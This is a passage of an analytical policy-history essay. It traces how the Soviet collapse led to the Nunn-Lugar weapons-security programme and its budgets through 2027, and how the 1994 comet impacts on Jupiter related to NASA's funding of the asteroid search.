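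This is only a request, and the Earth science total also covers land, oceans, ice and weather, so it doesn't show how much ozone research would lose. But the request would end or delay some of NASA's development of new Earth-observing instruments, which take years to build. The Punta Arenas flights were possible at such short notice in 1987 partly because other research programmes had already paid for most of the equipment on board.

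## The Soviet collapse and the vote to secure nuclear weapons, from 1991 to the present

In 1991 the Soviet Union had something like 30,000 nuclear weapons, and its government was losing control of the country. The United States could not reduce this danger by regulating companies. To get the weapons guarded or dismantled faster than the Soviets could manage alone, Congress would have to spend public money on a state that had been the main U.S. enemy for four decades. A proposal to do so died in mid-November, but less than two weeks later the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a smaller version.

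### The coup and the first proposal

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take over the government. Their coup collapsed within days, but Gorbachev never recovered his authority, and the Soviet republics moved towards independence. Four of them (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan) had nuclear weapons on their territory, and it was unclear who would own them once the Soviet Union broke up. Specialists worried that guards might sell a warhead, that a local commander might seize one, or that scientists who had gone unpaid for months might take jobs in Iran or North Korea.

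Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at a conference in Budapest when the coup began. In *Sen. Sam Nunn*, Budjeryn (2017) recorded his account of what followed. After Gorbachev's release, a Russian friend called Nunn and urged him to come to Moscow. He spent about three days there, listened to the republics' leaders debate the break-up of the union, and met Gorbachev for half an hour. Nunn asked him whether he had kept full control of the nuclear arsenal during his captivity. For the first time in their meetings, Gorbachev did not answer. Nunn says he and his staff started work on a bill during the flight home.

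Nunn's concern began long before the coup. As a young senator in 1974 and 1975, he visited NATO bases where officers told him in confidence about drugs, drink and low morale among the American troops guarding tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons after the defeat in Vietnam. He expected the loss of an empire to affect Soviet soldiers far more. Since 1982 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a charitable foundation, had paid for American and Soviet specialists to meet and discuss how to avoid nuclear war. By 1991 Nunn sat on a small Carnegie committee on the spread of weapons with Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, and William Perry, a Stanford professor who later became defence secretary.

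The public learned of the coup at the same time as officials, but most Americans had no reason to connect it with stolen warheads. The collapse therefore only partly fits the definition of a focusing event. It drew wide attention to the Soviet Union, but the weapons worried mainly specialists, and someone would have to explain the danger to everyone else.

Nunn and Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed about $1 billion in aid for both the weapons and humanitarian relief. Polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviets, and some senators told Nunn that they could not defend the idea in a one-minute sound bite, so he and Aspin had to withdraw it. The Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’* quoted a senior official in the George H. W. Bush administration on the "strange mood" in Congress, where opposition to aid for any country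 was high after a stock market fall and recent election results.

### The second attempt

On 21 November, a Harvard team released *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how to control the arsenal of a disintegrating state. The physicist Ashton Carter, a co-author, presented the findings that morning to a group of senators whom Nunn and Lugar had invited to breakfast. He argued that the Soviets had about 15,000 tactical weapons to dismantle and could manage 2,000 a year without American technical help, so the job would take more than seven years. "We just don't have that kind of time," Carter said. The newspaper called it a six-month study, which would mean it began before the coup, although much of it must have taken shape afterwards.

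The same day, fifteen senators from both parties asked for up to $500 million. The money could pay only for reducing the Soviet military threat, mainly by securing and destroying weapons. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the plan, later listed items dropped from it, including humanitarian aid and retraining for Soviet soldiers and arms workers. By Monday 25 November, Nunn and Lugar had 24 other senators as co-sponsors. They attached the plan as an amendment to a separate bill on transferring surplus American tanks and artillery to NATO allies under a new treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

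The Senate adopted the amendment that day by 86 votes to 8. All eight opponents were Republicans, but most Republicans voted for it. A few hours later, senators voted 87 to 7 to let the president spend up to $200 million on an emergency airlift of food and medicine. They then passed the whole bill by voice vote. The House agreed to a version of it, and Bush signed the law on 12 December. The Soviet Union formally ceased to exist two weeks later.

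Accounts give the programme's size as $400 million, $500 million or $700 million. The Senate's weapons amendment allowed up to $500 million, and adding the airlift gives the figure in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*. Congress lowered the weapons limit to $400 million in the final law, and most histories use that figure. Each sum was a ceiling on how much the president could take from existing defence money, and he could choose to spend none of it.

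### The argument on the Senate floor

Supporters did not want to call the money aid. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democrat who chaired the Appropriations Committee, said he had voted against most foreign aid for years and would probably do so again. He supported the amendment because he thought it would make Americans safer and a smaller Soviet arsenal might let Congress move money from defence to roads and schools. Paul Sarbanes of Maryland argued that leaving the weapons intact could cost the defence budget far more than $500 million. John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, compared the cost with the tens of billions the country had spent deterring those weapons.

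The most basic objection was that the Soviet Union was still an enemy. Nunn recalls often being asked, in different ways, why American taxpayers should support it. Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274*, an entry in a database of congressional votes, summarises the conditions the amendment set in response. Before any money moved, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to investing substantial resources of its own in the work, obeying arms control agreements and respecting human rights. The recipient also had to forgo excessive military modernisation and let Americans verify that it was destroying weapons. Where appropriate, recipients would also have to repay some of the cost in natural resources or other materials.

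Critics also complained that the Soviets had caused their own troubles. William Cohen of Maine, a Republican who co-sponsored the airlift, conceded much of this. He said the Soviet army had used scarce railway wagons to move more than 50,000 pieces of equipment to areas the new treaty did not cover, while a record harvest never got to market. He still thought the airlift was more urgent than the weapons programme, because hunger that winter could bring a hostile government to power before any weapons were dismantled.

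James Sasser of Tennessee, the Democrat who chaired the Budget Committee, worried that funding the airlift would break a budget rule. An agreement from the previous year kept defence, domestic and international spending separate, and the Senate had already rejected attempts to move defence money to other uses. Sasser thought that breaking the rule for Moscow would be hard to defend at home. David Boren of Oklahoma, the airlift's chief sponsor and chairman of the Intelligence Committee, satisfied him by keeping the money in the defence accounts and requiring the president to declare an emergency before using it.

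Bob Dole, the Republican leader, was more concerned with fairness to Bush, whom Democrats had accused of caring more about foreigners than about Americans. Dole said that if the Senate voted for the money, it would be unfair to attack the president for spending it. Al Gore, then a Democratic senator from Tennessee, agreed. Bush had done little to advance the plan. On 21 November, a White House spokesman said that the administration needed no further authority or aid for the Soviets that year. During the debate, Nunn could report only that officials did not oppose the plan, although the Los Angeles Times described the White House as supporting the new version.

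### Why the second attempt passed

The coup happened three months before both attempts, so it cannot explain why one failed and the other succeeded. Dividing the package probably helped more than shrinking it did, since senators could vote on the weapons first and then treat the airlift as another measure to keep those weapons in safe hands. The usual explanation is that the second proposal had a narrower purpose, and senators could indeed defend a vote to destroy warheads more easily than a vote for $1 billion in general aid. But the airlift, which helped with the supposedly unpopular humanitarian relief, passed on the same day with one more vote, bringing the total the Senate approved to $700 million of the original billion.

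The sponsors may have mattered most to the vote. The first plan had come from the Democratic leadership, and its opponents feared the voters more than they doubted the danger. Senators who voted yes were much less open to attack at the next election once the plan had Lugar as co-author and many Republican co-sponsors, and Dole had publicly asked for a truce. Boren could also tell colleagues that the intelligence agencies had clearly warned his committee of instability.

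The Harvard study gave the sponsors a number and a reason to act quickly. Its separate effect is hard to judge because the senators announced their plan the day the study came out. Nunn and Lugar already knew the subject well, so the study probably did more to persuade their colleagues than to shape the proposal.

The vote was also easier because the plan relied on authority to transfer existing defence money and, according to the Los Angeles Times, would take no more than a sixth of one per cent of the defence budget.

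The situation also worsened between the two attempts. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, told the Senate that a group of Soviet scientists, led by a deputy minister for atomic energy, had come to Washington to ask for technical and financial help dismantling weapons. Soviet political figures visiting that month warned Boren that food shortages could bring down the government. The collapse was still unfolding, so some of the change in Congress may simply have been a response to fresh news.

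Kingdon's account of policy windows fits these events, with Nunn and Lugar as the policy entrepreneurs. The failure two weeks earlier is more informative, because it shows that Congress could still refuse to spend while a superpower fell apart. The Soviets had already offered to dismantle most of their tactical weapons, so some of the work would have happened without the collapse. But it is hard to imagine an intact Soviet Union letting the Pentagon pay for it.

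### Permission to spend and actual spending

The tank bill was not an appropriations bill, so the amendment could not release any money by itself. It allowed transfers only "to the extent provided in appropriations Acts". Byrd pointed out that Congress had one suitable bill left before it adjourned, an emergency supplemental, and that the next chance would probably not come until February. He added a clause urging the negotiators on the supplemental to permit the transfers, and warned that otherwise two months might pass with nothing done.

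Congress approved the spending less than four months after the coup, for a fiscal year already under way, but spending the money took much longer. In *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, a history for the Congressional Research Service, Woolf (2001) reports that the Bush administration spent less than $30 million in the first year. By June 1994, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, officials had committed $223 million of the $969 million total to projects and paid out about $50 million. Permission to spend $329 million had expired by the end of that fiscal year.

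The delay had several causes. The Bush administration thought the programme premature and believed defence money should go to American defence projects. It sent negotiators to Moscow but, in Woolf's account, did little to choose specific projects until Congress lost patience. The United States also needed a legal agreement with each country, covering matters such as customs and the status of American staff, before any equipment could arrive. Russia signed in June 1992, Belarus that October, Ukraine in October 1993 and Kazakhstan in December 1993. In states that were only months old, it was often unclear which official had the authority to make an agreement. The Pentagon then used its standard contracting procedures, and did not set up a separate office to speed them up until early 1994.

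Some early choices were rather haphazard. Heather Wilson, cited by Woolf, wrote in 1993 that the first list of equipment, which included bullet-proof blankets and railway wagons for moving warheads, came largely from cocktail-party conversations with Russian delegates.

The source of the money may also have slowed the programme. Every dollar had to come out of funds the Pentagon already had for operations and maintenance or working capital, which gave officials a reason to wait. Relying on transfers seems to have made the programme easy to vote for but harder to carry out. Congress extended the first year's transfer authority and allowed another $400 million in transfers for 1993. For 1994 and 1995, the Clinton administration requested new appropriations of $400 million a year, and Congress approved them, giving the programme its own money from then on.

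The emergency vote saved surprisingly little time over the ordinary budget process. A Pentagon request sent to the budget office in September 1991 could have produced money on 1 October 1992, and by that date the Pentagon had spent almost none of the emergency money. But the vote did let American negotiators offer something immediately, and a promise can influence a government before any equipment arrives.

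Perry and Aspin, both defence secretaries under Clinton, strongly supported the programme, and Nunn says it gained momentum only then. By January 2001 the Pentagon had committed more than $2.6 billion and spent nearly $2 billion.

### The case that the money was wasted

In March 1996 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Rich Kelly's *The Nunn-Lugar Act: A Wasteful and Dangerous Illusion*, which urged Congress to end the funding. Kelly accepted that the danger had been real in 1991, but argued that the urgency had passed and that an emergency effort had become a Pentagon bureaucracy. He said the program was paying to convert arms factories to civilian use and to house retired officers, while its central purpose, destroying nuclear weapons, remained unfulfilled. Worse, he argued, American money covered costs the Russian military would otherwise have had to meet, which freed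 funds for modern weapons and the war in Chechnya.

Some members of Congress agreed. In May 1996 Representative Gerald Solomon complained that the United States was subsidising the removal of old missiles while Russia built new ones. Auditors had found evidence of poor management in October 1994, as the Pentagon had neither estimated the programme's total cost nor begun to audit how recipients used the aid. Congress then demanded a cost estimate, a multi-year plan and a report on how the Pentagon would check the aid's use, according to a 1995 GAO follow-up report.

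Nunn replied that the Russians received equipment and expertise for particular jobs, and no cash they could divert. This is only a partial answer, because free equipment saves Russia as much money as a cash grant would if Russia would have paid for the job anyway. The Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia had begun scrapping missiles before American help arrived, or that it could probably meet its treaty obligations alone. Its better argument was that Russia, without aid, would have put modernisation first and safe disposal of old weapons last, so cutting the aid would have slowed disposal without stopping modernisation.

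Supporters also said that Kelly was measuring the wrong thing. The programme paid for secure transport and storage of warheads, and for removing the missiles and launchers that would have carried them. It was never meant to dismantle the warheads directly, which Russian officials insisted on doing themselves.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. Sceptics noted that the three countries had received little American money when they decided to do so. The Clinton administration replied that the promise of aid had mattered more than the amount delivered. All three countries had agreed in 1992 to give up the weapons, then hesitated, partly over the cost of destroying missiles and bases, and went ahead after Washington offered to help pay. This sequence supports the administration's view, but security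 guarantees and diplomatic pressure also played a part, and nobody can say how much the money contributed.

Kelly's charge that the programme had achieved little was fair for its first years, when it had spent little, but less fair as spending grew. The subsidy argument is strongest for missiles that Russia was going to scrap anyway, and much weaker for the three smaller countries or for the 600 kilograms of enriched uranium that American teams removed from poorly guarded storage in Kazakhstan. The sums were also small compared with the roughly $8 billion a year that the United States was spending to maintain and operate its own long-range nuclear forces. Nunn told Budjeryn he was certain the programme had prevented some catastrophes, but admitted that nobody would ever know how many.

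Congress rejected Kelly's main recommendation but acted on some of his complaints. In 1992 and 1993 it had widened the programme to include defence conversion, officers' housing and environmental clean-up, much of which was the kind of spending Nunn and Lugar had cut from their amendment to get it passed. Between 1995 and 1997 it barred the programme from paying for any of the three.

### Thirty-five years of budgets

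The table gives the Pentagon's programme at intervals. The last column is a rough conversion based on American consumer prices.

| Fiscal year | Pentagon programme | In 1992 dollars | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $400 million | $400 million | Permission to transfer, mostly unused that year |
| 1994 | $400 million | about $380 million | New appropriation |
| 1996 | $300 million | about $270 million | After some projects moved to other departments |
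| 2000 | $475.5 million | about $390 million | Approved by Congress |
| 2014 | $581.5 million | about $340 million | Last budget before the steep fall |
| 2016 | $358.5 million | about $210 million | Approved by Congress |
| 2026 | $282.8 million | about $120 million | Enacted |
| 2027 | $221.3 million | about $90 million | President's request only |

The spending easily meets the duration test because the programme did not exist before 1991. But the Pentagon's share kept pace with inflation for only about the first decade, and even the large 2014 budget was smaller, after inflation, than the sum Congress had permitted in 1992.

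These figures leave out a growing part of the effort. The apparent cut in 1996 reflects the transfer of some projects out of the Pentagon. Congress gave the Energy Department $70 million and the State Department $33 million that year to continue them. With the Pentagon's own amount, the total was $403 million, almost exactly the old level. After that, most of the growth was at the Energy Department, which helped Russia guard and account for the uranium and plutonium that others might use to make a bomb.

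### Smuggling and the attacks of September 2001

The fear of immediate chaos had passed by 1993, and Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict that support would then decline. New alarms helped prevent that. Newspapers reported that smugglers were carrying nuclear material out of the former Soviet Union into Western Europe, although most of it was unsuitable for weapons. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, which made terrorism with weapons of mass destruction seem much less theoretical. Experts told Congress in 1996 that security at Russian nuclear and chemical sites was crumbling and that the sites had no proper accounting of what they held.

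That summer Nunn, Lugar and Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, won $94 million more for 1997 than the Clinton administration had requested, with $37 million for the Pentagon and $57 million for the Energy Department. This raised the two departments' combined requests by about 22 per cent. The decision followed the alarms and responded directly to them. But Nunn had opened Senate hearings on nuclear trafficking that March, so he had helped create the public record of the danger he wanted money to address. A smuggling case by itself might have had no lasting effect, but some senators already had a programme ready to expand. Woolf attributes part of the Senate's greater generosity to the sponsors' continued activity.

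By early 2001 support looked less secure. In January a task force for the Energy Department described the possible theft of Russian weapons or materials as the United States' "most urgent unmet national security threat" and called for $30 billion over ten years. In March, however, newspapers reported that George W. Bush's new administration was likely to propose sharp cuts to the department's programmes in Russia. GAO had given sceptics some evidence in 1999, when it found that Russian institutes had received only about a third of the funds in one scheme to employ weapons scientists.

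The attacks of 11 September 2001 largely settled whether the subject deserved attention. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, nearly every analyst who followed the programmes now described them as a way to keep such weapons from terrorists. The administration said in early 2003 that it had widened the programme's focus to support the war on terrorism, and its later budgets put more into border controls and the search for radioactive sources that could be used in a "dirty bomb". In 2004 the Pentagon used threat-reduction money outside the former Soviet Union for the first time, to destroy chemical weapons in Albania.

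In the 2001 budget, the last before the attacks, the Pentagon and the Energy Department together had about $650 million for this work. By 2013 all the agencies involved were spending around $1.65 billion, nearly twice as much after inflation, although the 2001 figure leaves out the State Department's smaller programmes. The Energy Department's spending grew more than fourfold in real terms, to $1.26 billion, but never came near the $3 billion a year that the task force had wanted.

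The attacks account for only part of the increase. Barack Obama also made securing nuclear material around the world a priority, and held international summits on it. Nor was the growth steady. *Funding for U.S. Efforts to Improve Controls Over Nuclear Weapons*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-founded, found that Bush's request for 2008 would have reduced overall funding, barely six years after the attacks. The clearest effect of the attacks was to give the programmes a justification that no longer depended on Russia being weak.

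### The end of the Russian agreement and the latest budgets

That change proved useful, because Russia was becoming a less willing partner. The June 1992 agreement that gave American staff and contractors legal protection was due to expire in June 2013. Washington offered a draft extension with mostly the same terms, but Russian officials said in October 2012 that they were prepared to let the agreement lapse. Russia could now afford to do much of the work itself, and did not want American contractors inside sensitive military sites. Nunn told Budjeryn that the United States had kept treating Russia as the junior partner for too long, and should have noticed its growing resentment sooner.

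A narrower arrangement allowed some work on nuclear materials to continue, but Russia's defence ministry took no part in it. After Russia seized parts of Ukraine in 2014, members of Congress questioned whether the remaining projects should continue. Late that year, Russia told the United States that it would accept no more help securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

The budget for the Pentagon's programme fell from $581.5 million in 2014 to $365.1 million in 2015, and the total for all agencies fell from $1.59 billion to $1.25 billion. Some of the decline reflected success, since a programme to destroy missiles and chemical weapons should shrink as it destroys them. A project to protect Jordan's border was also nearing completion.

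The remaining work had largely changed purpose. In the 2016 request, nearly 60 per cent of the Pentagon's money for this work was for countering biological threats, including through safer laboratories and disease surveillance in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. As with the ozone fund's later spending on greenhouse gases, the original shock explains the institution's existence better than its current spending.

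Congress provided $282.8 million for 2026. The Trump administration requested $221.3 million for 2027, a cut of 22 per cent, according to the *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department). In that document, the administration attributes the cut to new defence priorities and a wish for allies to carry more of the burden, not to an end to the danger from these weapons.

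The Energy Department's spending has held up better. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* puts the 2027 request for the department's nuclear non-proliferation account at $2.39 billion. The account also covers nuclear counterterrorism and other work unconnected to the Soviet collapse, so only part of the request belongs to the programme that Nunn and Lugar began.

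## The comet impact on Jupiter and the search for asteroids, 1989 to 2009

In 1994 Congress gave the Pentagon $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, while NASA was spending about $1 million a year on the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. That July, pieces of a comet crashed into Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. Before the last piece had hit, members of Congress were asking NASA for a plan to find every large asteroid that could strike here. NASA's spending on the search did not reach $3 million a year until 1998, and by then several other events could explain the increase, though people often date the American search from the week of the impacts.

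### What astronomers knew before 1994

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had killed the dinosaurs. They had found that Italian rock from the time of the extinction contained a layer rich in iridium, a metal much rarer in the Earth's crust than in asteroids. Geologists later traced the impact to a buried crater in Yucatán, Mexico. An impact that large happens perhaps once in 100 million years, but smaller asteroids are far more numerous and hit far more often.

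In 1981, NASA held a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, on the danger of asteroid impacts. The geologist Eugene Shoemaker chaired it, and the participants drafted a 90-page report that was never published. Some people suspected NASA of suppressing it because it discussed using nuclear explosives against asteroids. The astronomer Clark Chapman, who had taken part, interviewed those involved and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work to finish it (Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*).

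Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of the danger until 1989, when a small asteroid, later named Asclepius, passed the Earth. In a press release, NASA called it a near miss and said it would have hit if it had arrived six hours earlier. The claim was wrong, because the two orbits do not quite cross, but it made headlines around the world. That year Chapman and another astronomer, David Morrison, published a popular book with a chapter on the Snowmass findings. In June Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff, including Terry Dawson, who worked for George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the House science committee for years.

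In 1990 the main professional society of American aerospace engineers lobbied Congress for a better asteroid search. At Brown's request, Dawson drafted language directing NASA to conduct two studies, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting them. Asclepius probably helped prompt this request, but so did the book, the briefing and the engineers' lobbying, and Congress had asked only for studies.

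NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), the report of the detection study that Morrison chaired, proposed a worldwide network of six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors. The network would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, or roughly $300 million over 25 years. At the existing rate of discovery, a nearly complete count of the large asteroids would have taken several centuries.

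The deflection study, held at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in early 1992, did the cause real damage. Its most prominent participant was the physicist Edward Teller, a champion of the Reagan-era plan to shoot down missiles from space. Many of the proposals would have used technology from that plan against small asteroids, which Chapman thought burned up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Teller also wanted to practise by bombing an asteroid. The organisers kept reporters out, and the press soon suspected weapons scientists of looking for work after the Cold War. A Wall Street Journal headline read, "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Others suspected the astronomers of wanting new telescopes. Comedians had already mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for taking the subject seriously.

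NASA wanted little to do with the asteroid search. Wesley Huntress, the official in charge, thought it competed with the basic science he preferred. NASA printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press release. In 1992 it offered $1.5 million for search projects, but less than $500,000 was left when it awarded the grants in 1993.

Brian Marsden of Harvard raised another false alarm in autumn 1992, when he announced that Comet Swift–Tuttle might hit the Earth more than a century later. Newsweek put the danger on its cover, but in a poll reported in early 1993, only a quarter of respondents had heard of it.

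The situation was promising by Kingdon's criteria, because there was latent concern, a costed proposal and a policy entrepreneur, Brown, who had a committee. But the agency that would have to carry out the plan didn't want it, and Congress had no strong reason to insist.

### How a rare impact becomes a 1 in 20,000 risk

In early 1994, Chapman and Morrison estimated in *Nature* that an American had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an asteroid or comet impact. Impacts have killed few people, if any, in recorded history, but the estimate is this high because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number of deaths.

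Most of the risk comes from objects more than about 1.5 kilometres wide. One of these would throw up enough dust to dim the sun for months and ruin harvests everywhere. Suppose that such an impact happens once in 300,000 years and kills a quarter of the world's population, which are round numbers within the range that specialists used. The calculation is then:

1. The chance of an impact in any year is 1 in 300,000.
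2. A given person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying if it happens, so the yearly risk of death is 1 in 1.2 million.
3. Over a life of 70 years, the risk is about 1 in 17,000.

In 1998, Chapman showed Congress a table comparing the risk of dying in an impact with other risks (Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*). In the table, an American was as likely to die in an impact as in a passenger aircraft crash, and more likely than in a flood (1 in 30,000) or a tornado (1 in 60,000). The chance of dying in a car accident was far higher, at 1 in 100.

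The estimate assumes that a quarter of humanity would die, which nobody can test. If the share were a tenth, the lifetime risk would fall to about 1 in 43,000. Napier (2015) argues that the estimate is too low because it omits giant comets from the outer solar system, which can break up and bombard the Earth on and off for up to 100,000 years.

The comparison with aircraft is also a little misleading. Planes crash every year, while in nearly every human lifetime no one will die from a large impact. Politicians can easily ignore the risk, since they will almost certainly never face the consequences. But a count of deaths leaves out what else would be lost if civilisation collapsed, which is arguably the best reason to care about the risk.

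The estimate also treats an impact as a matter of chance, but a large asteroid either is or is not on course to hit the Earth this century, and astronomers with telescopes can find out decades ahead. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, made this point to Congress. A survey that finds 90 per cent of the large asteroids, and shows that none is on course to hit, removes about 90 per cent of the risk from large asteroids without deflecting any of them, and is cheaper than the remedies for most natural disasters.

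Smaller objects added much less to the total risk. In *The Impact Hazard*, a draft chapter, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) put the risk from explosions below 10 megatons at virtually zero, because so few of these objects get through the atmosphere. The early plans therefore concentrated on asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

### What observers saw on Jupiter

Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and David Levy discovered Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 orbiting Jupiter in early 1993. The Shoemakers have said that they received no NASA money that year, although NASA later took public credit for the find. Jupiter's gravity had torn the comet into 21 pieces, each up to two kilometres wide, which hit the planet over about a week in July 1994.

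The impacts produced fireballs and then dark clouds about as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see with small telescopes. Images from the Hubble Space Telescope and from as far away as the South Pole reached the public through the new World Wide Web. Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues estimated in *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* (1995) that the impacts released energy equivalent to millions of megatons of TNT, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons could produce.

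The comet only partly fits the definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, rare and spectacular, and the public saw it at the same time as officials, but it harmed nobody and showed only that something similar could happen to the Earth. It had little effect on estimates of the risk, because Jupiter gets hit at least a thousand times more often than the Earth does, but it made the danger much easier to imagine. At a hearing in March 1993, Brown had conceded that "none of our friends, relatives, or constituents" had ever died this way (Morrison 1999, *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*), but after July 1994 he could point to photographs of an impact.

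An impact on Earth a few months earlier had attracted almost no notice. On 1 February 1994 an object the size of a small house exploded over the South Pacific with the energy of a nuclear bomb. Military satellites recorded it and somebody reportedly alerted the White House, but the only known eyewitnesses were a couple of fishermen.

### A plan that arrived too late

The House science committee responded in July with an amendment to NASA's authorisation bill. The amendment directed NASA to work with the Pentagon and foreign space agencies to catalogue, within ten years, all comets and asteroids wider than one kilometre whose orbits cross the Earth's. NASA had until 1 February 1995 to submit a plan, with a budget for fiscal years 1996 to 2000. According to The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense*, the House passed the bill, but it never became law. As an authorisation, it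 would not have provided any money even if it had. NASA complied anyway and announced in August that Shoemaker would chair the planning committee.

The comet clearly prompted this request. Brown's committee had been pressing NASA since 1990, but it now had a deadline and a target of ten years instead of the 25 in Morrison's plan.

Shoemaker's committee found a far cheaper way to do the work. The Air Force had paid to develop better electronic light detectors, so fewer and smaller telescopes were now needed. The committee recommended two dedicated telescopes with two-metre mirrors, one of them already under construction, and one or two smaller existing telescopes. It asked for between $4.3 million and $6.2 million a year for five years, $24 million in all, and then about $3.5 million a year. The total over fifteen years was about $60 million, a fifth of the cost of the 1992 plan.

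With this funding, the committee expected the search to find 60 to 70 per cent of the large objects in ten years and over 90 per cent in fifteen. Help from the Air Force and other countries could raise the ten-year figure to 90 per cent. If NASA kept spending about $1 million a year, it would find only a quarter of the objects in ten years and would not reach 90 per cent until the mid-twenty-first century.

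Shoemaker was overcommitted again, and his committee published its plan late, in June 1995. NASA sent the plan to Congress in August but recommended against beginning the survey because its budget was under pressure. By then Republicans had won control of the House, Brown had lost his chairmanship and Dawson had left. Congress held no hearing on the plan.

On the original schedule, the plan would have reached Congress just as members began work on the 1996 appropriations. By August most of that work was over. The next opportunity was NASA's own request for 1997, due at the president's budget office in September, but NASA had just advised against the survey. Public interest in the comet had also faded, as Downs would have predicted. Given NASA's attitude, delivering the plan on time might not have saved it, but an enthusiastic chairman with recent photographs of Jupiter would have had a much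 better chance of overruling the agency in early 1995 than anyone had that autumn.

### Why the budget doubled in 1998

NASA's spending on the search rose slowly to between $1.4 million and $1.8 million a year, by Chapman's estimate. The agency paid only a quarter of the costs of Spacewatch, a leading search project at the University of Arizona, and private donors covered most of the rest. In May 1997, when two bright comets, Hyakutake and Hale–Bopp, were fresh in people's minds, NASA managers discussed impacts at a planning meeting, and the agency adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the objects over one kilometre within ten years. It added little money, perhaps because some officials wrongly believed the existing programme would be enough.

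Early in 1998 Carl Pilcher, the acting head of solar system exploration at NASA, decided to do more and called a meeting of specialists for 17 March. Six days before the meeting, the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, sent out a notice that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a kilometre wide, might hit the Earth in 2028. *Twenty years of planetary defense* (2018) explains that the notice was meant for the few astronomers who track asteroids. It reached the press and made headlines worldwide.

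The alarm lasted a day. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* reported that the predicted miss distance grew from 40,000 to 950,000 kilometres after researchers found earlier images of the asteroid. Chapman told Congress that observations published more than two months before the alarm were enough to rule out an impact without those images. Nobody had had the time or funding to analyse the observations properly.

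The House space subcommittee held a hearing on 21 May, while the comet film *Deep Impact* was in cinemas. Chapman testified that "the bald truth is that we are not conducting the Spaceguard Survey." Astronomers had found about 245 of an estimated 2,000 asteroids over a kilometre wide, or 12 per cent, and at the current rate they would need nearly a century to find 90 per cent. He added that *Deep Impact* had probably already earned more than the whole survey would cost.

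Pilcher replied that NASA had doubled its spending to $3 million and would keep it at least that high, according to *Asteroids* (1998), NASA's summary of the hearing. He refused to build a two-metre telescope, saying that upgrades to existing telescopes would be enough. Dana Rohrabacher, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, complained that NASA could find $50 million for a satellite to broadcast pictures of the Earth, a favourite project of Vice President Al Gore, but not a few million for the asteroid search. Gregory Canavan, a physicist from Los Alamos, thought that the search budget was still a third to a half too low.

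The films are the weakest explanation for the increase. *Deep Impact* had just opened when Pilcher announced the increase, and *Armageddon* did not open until July. NASA may have anticipated the publicity, but it had set its new goal and Pilcher had begun his review before either film opened.

The XF11 alarm is a more plausible cause of the expansion, because it came ten weeks before the announcement, dominated the news and revived congressional interest. But Pilcher had already decided to expand the search and called the meeting, so the alarm probably made an existing plan easier to approve. Its effect on organisation was clearer, as it exposed a shortage of people to check orbits, and in July NASA announced a new office at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California to coordinate the work.

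Judging by the sequence of events, I think Brown and Rohrabacher mattered more than either, because they kept asking when nothing was in the news.

Brown had pressed NASA since 1990, through a change of president and a change of majority in Congress. Because the two men came from opposite parties, NASA could not expect the pressure to end with the next election. Agencies also like to bring good news to a hostile hearing, which may be why Pilcher announced a doubled budget, although no document confirms this.

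The comet's contribution was less direct. Three NASA officials, Landis, Johnson and Fast, wrote in 2023 in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that it gave "significant impetus that eventually led" to the programme, and "eventually" seems right. The comet led to the ten-year goal and the cheap, detailed plan that everyone at the 1998 hearing used to judge NASA. Without that plan, Rohrabacher would have been asking for a $300 million network. But the comet cannot explain why the money arrived in 1998, after NASA had declined for three years to carry out the plan.

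### A decade at the same level

The increase lasted, but hardly any further increase followed. The table combines figures from Shoemaker and colleagues, Chapman and the 1998 hearing with later ones from SpaceRef's *House Science Committee Hearing Charter* (2002) and Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019).

| Fiscal year | NASA's spending on the search | Recent events |
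|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About $1 million | Comet impacts on Jupiter, July 1994 |
| About 1997 | $1.4–1.8 million | Two bright comets, 1996 and 1997 |
| 1998 | $3 million | XF11 alarm, March 1998 |
| 2001 and 2002 | $3.5 million a year | Several asteroids pass close to the Earth |
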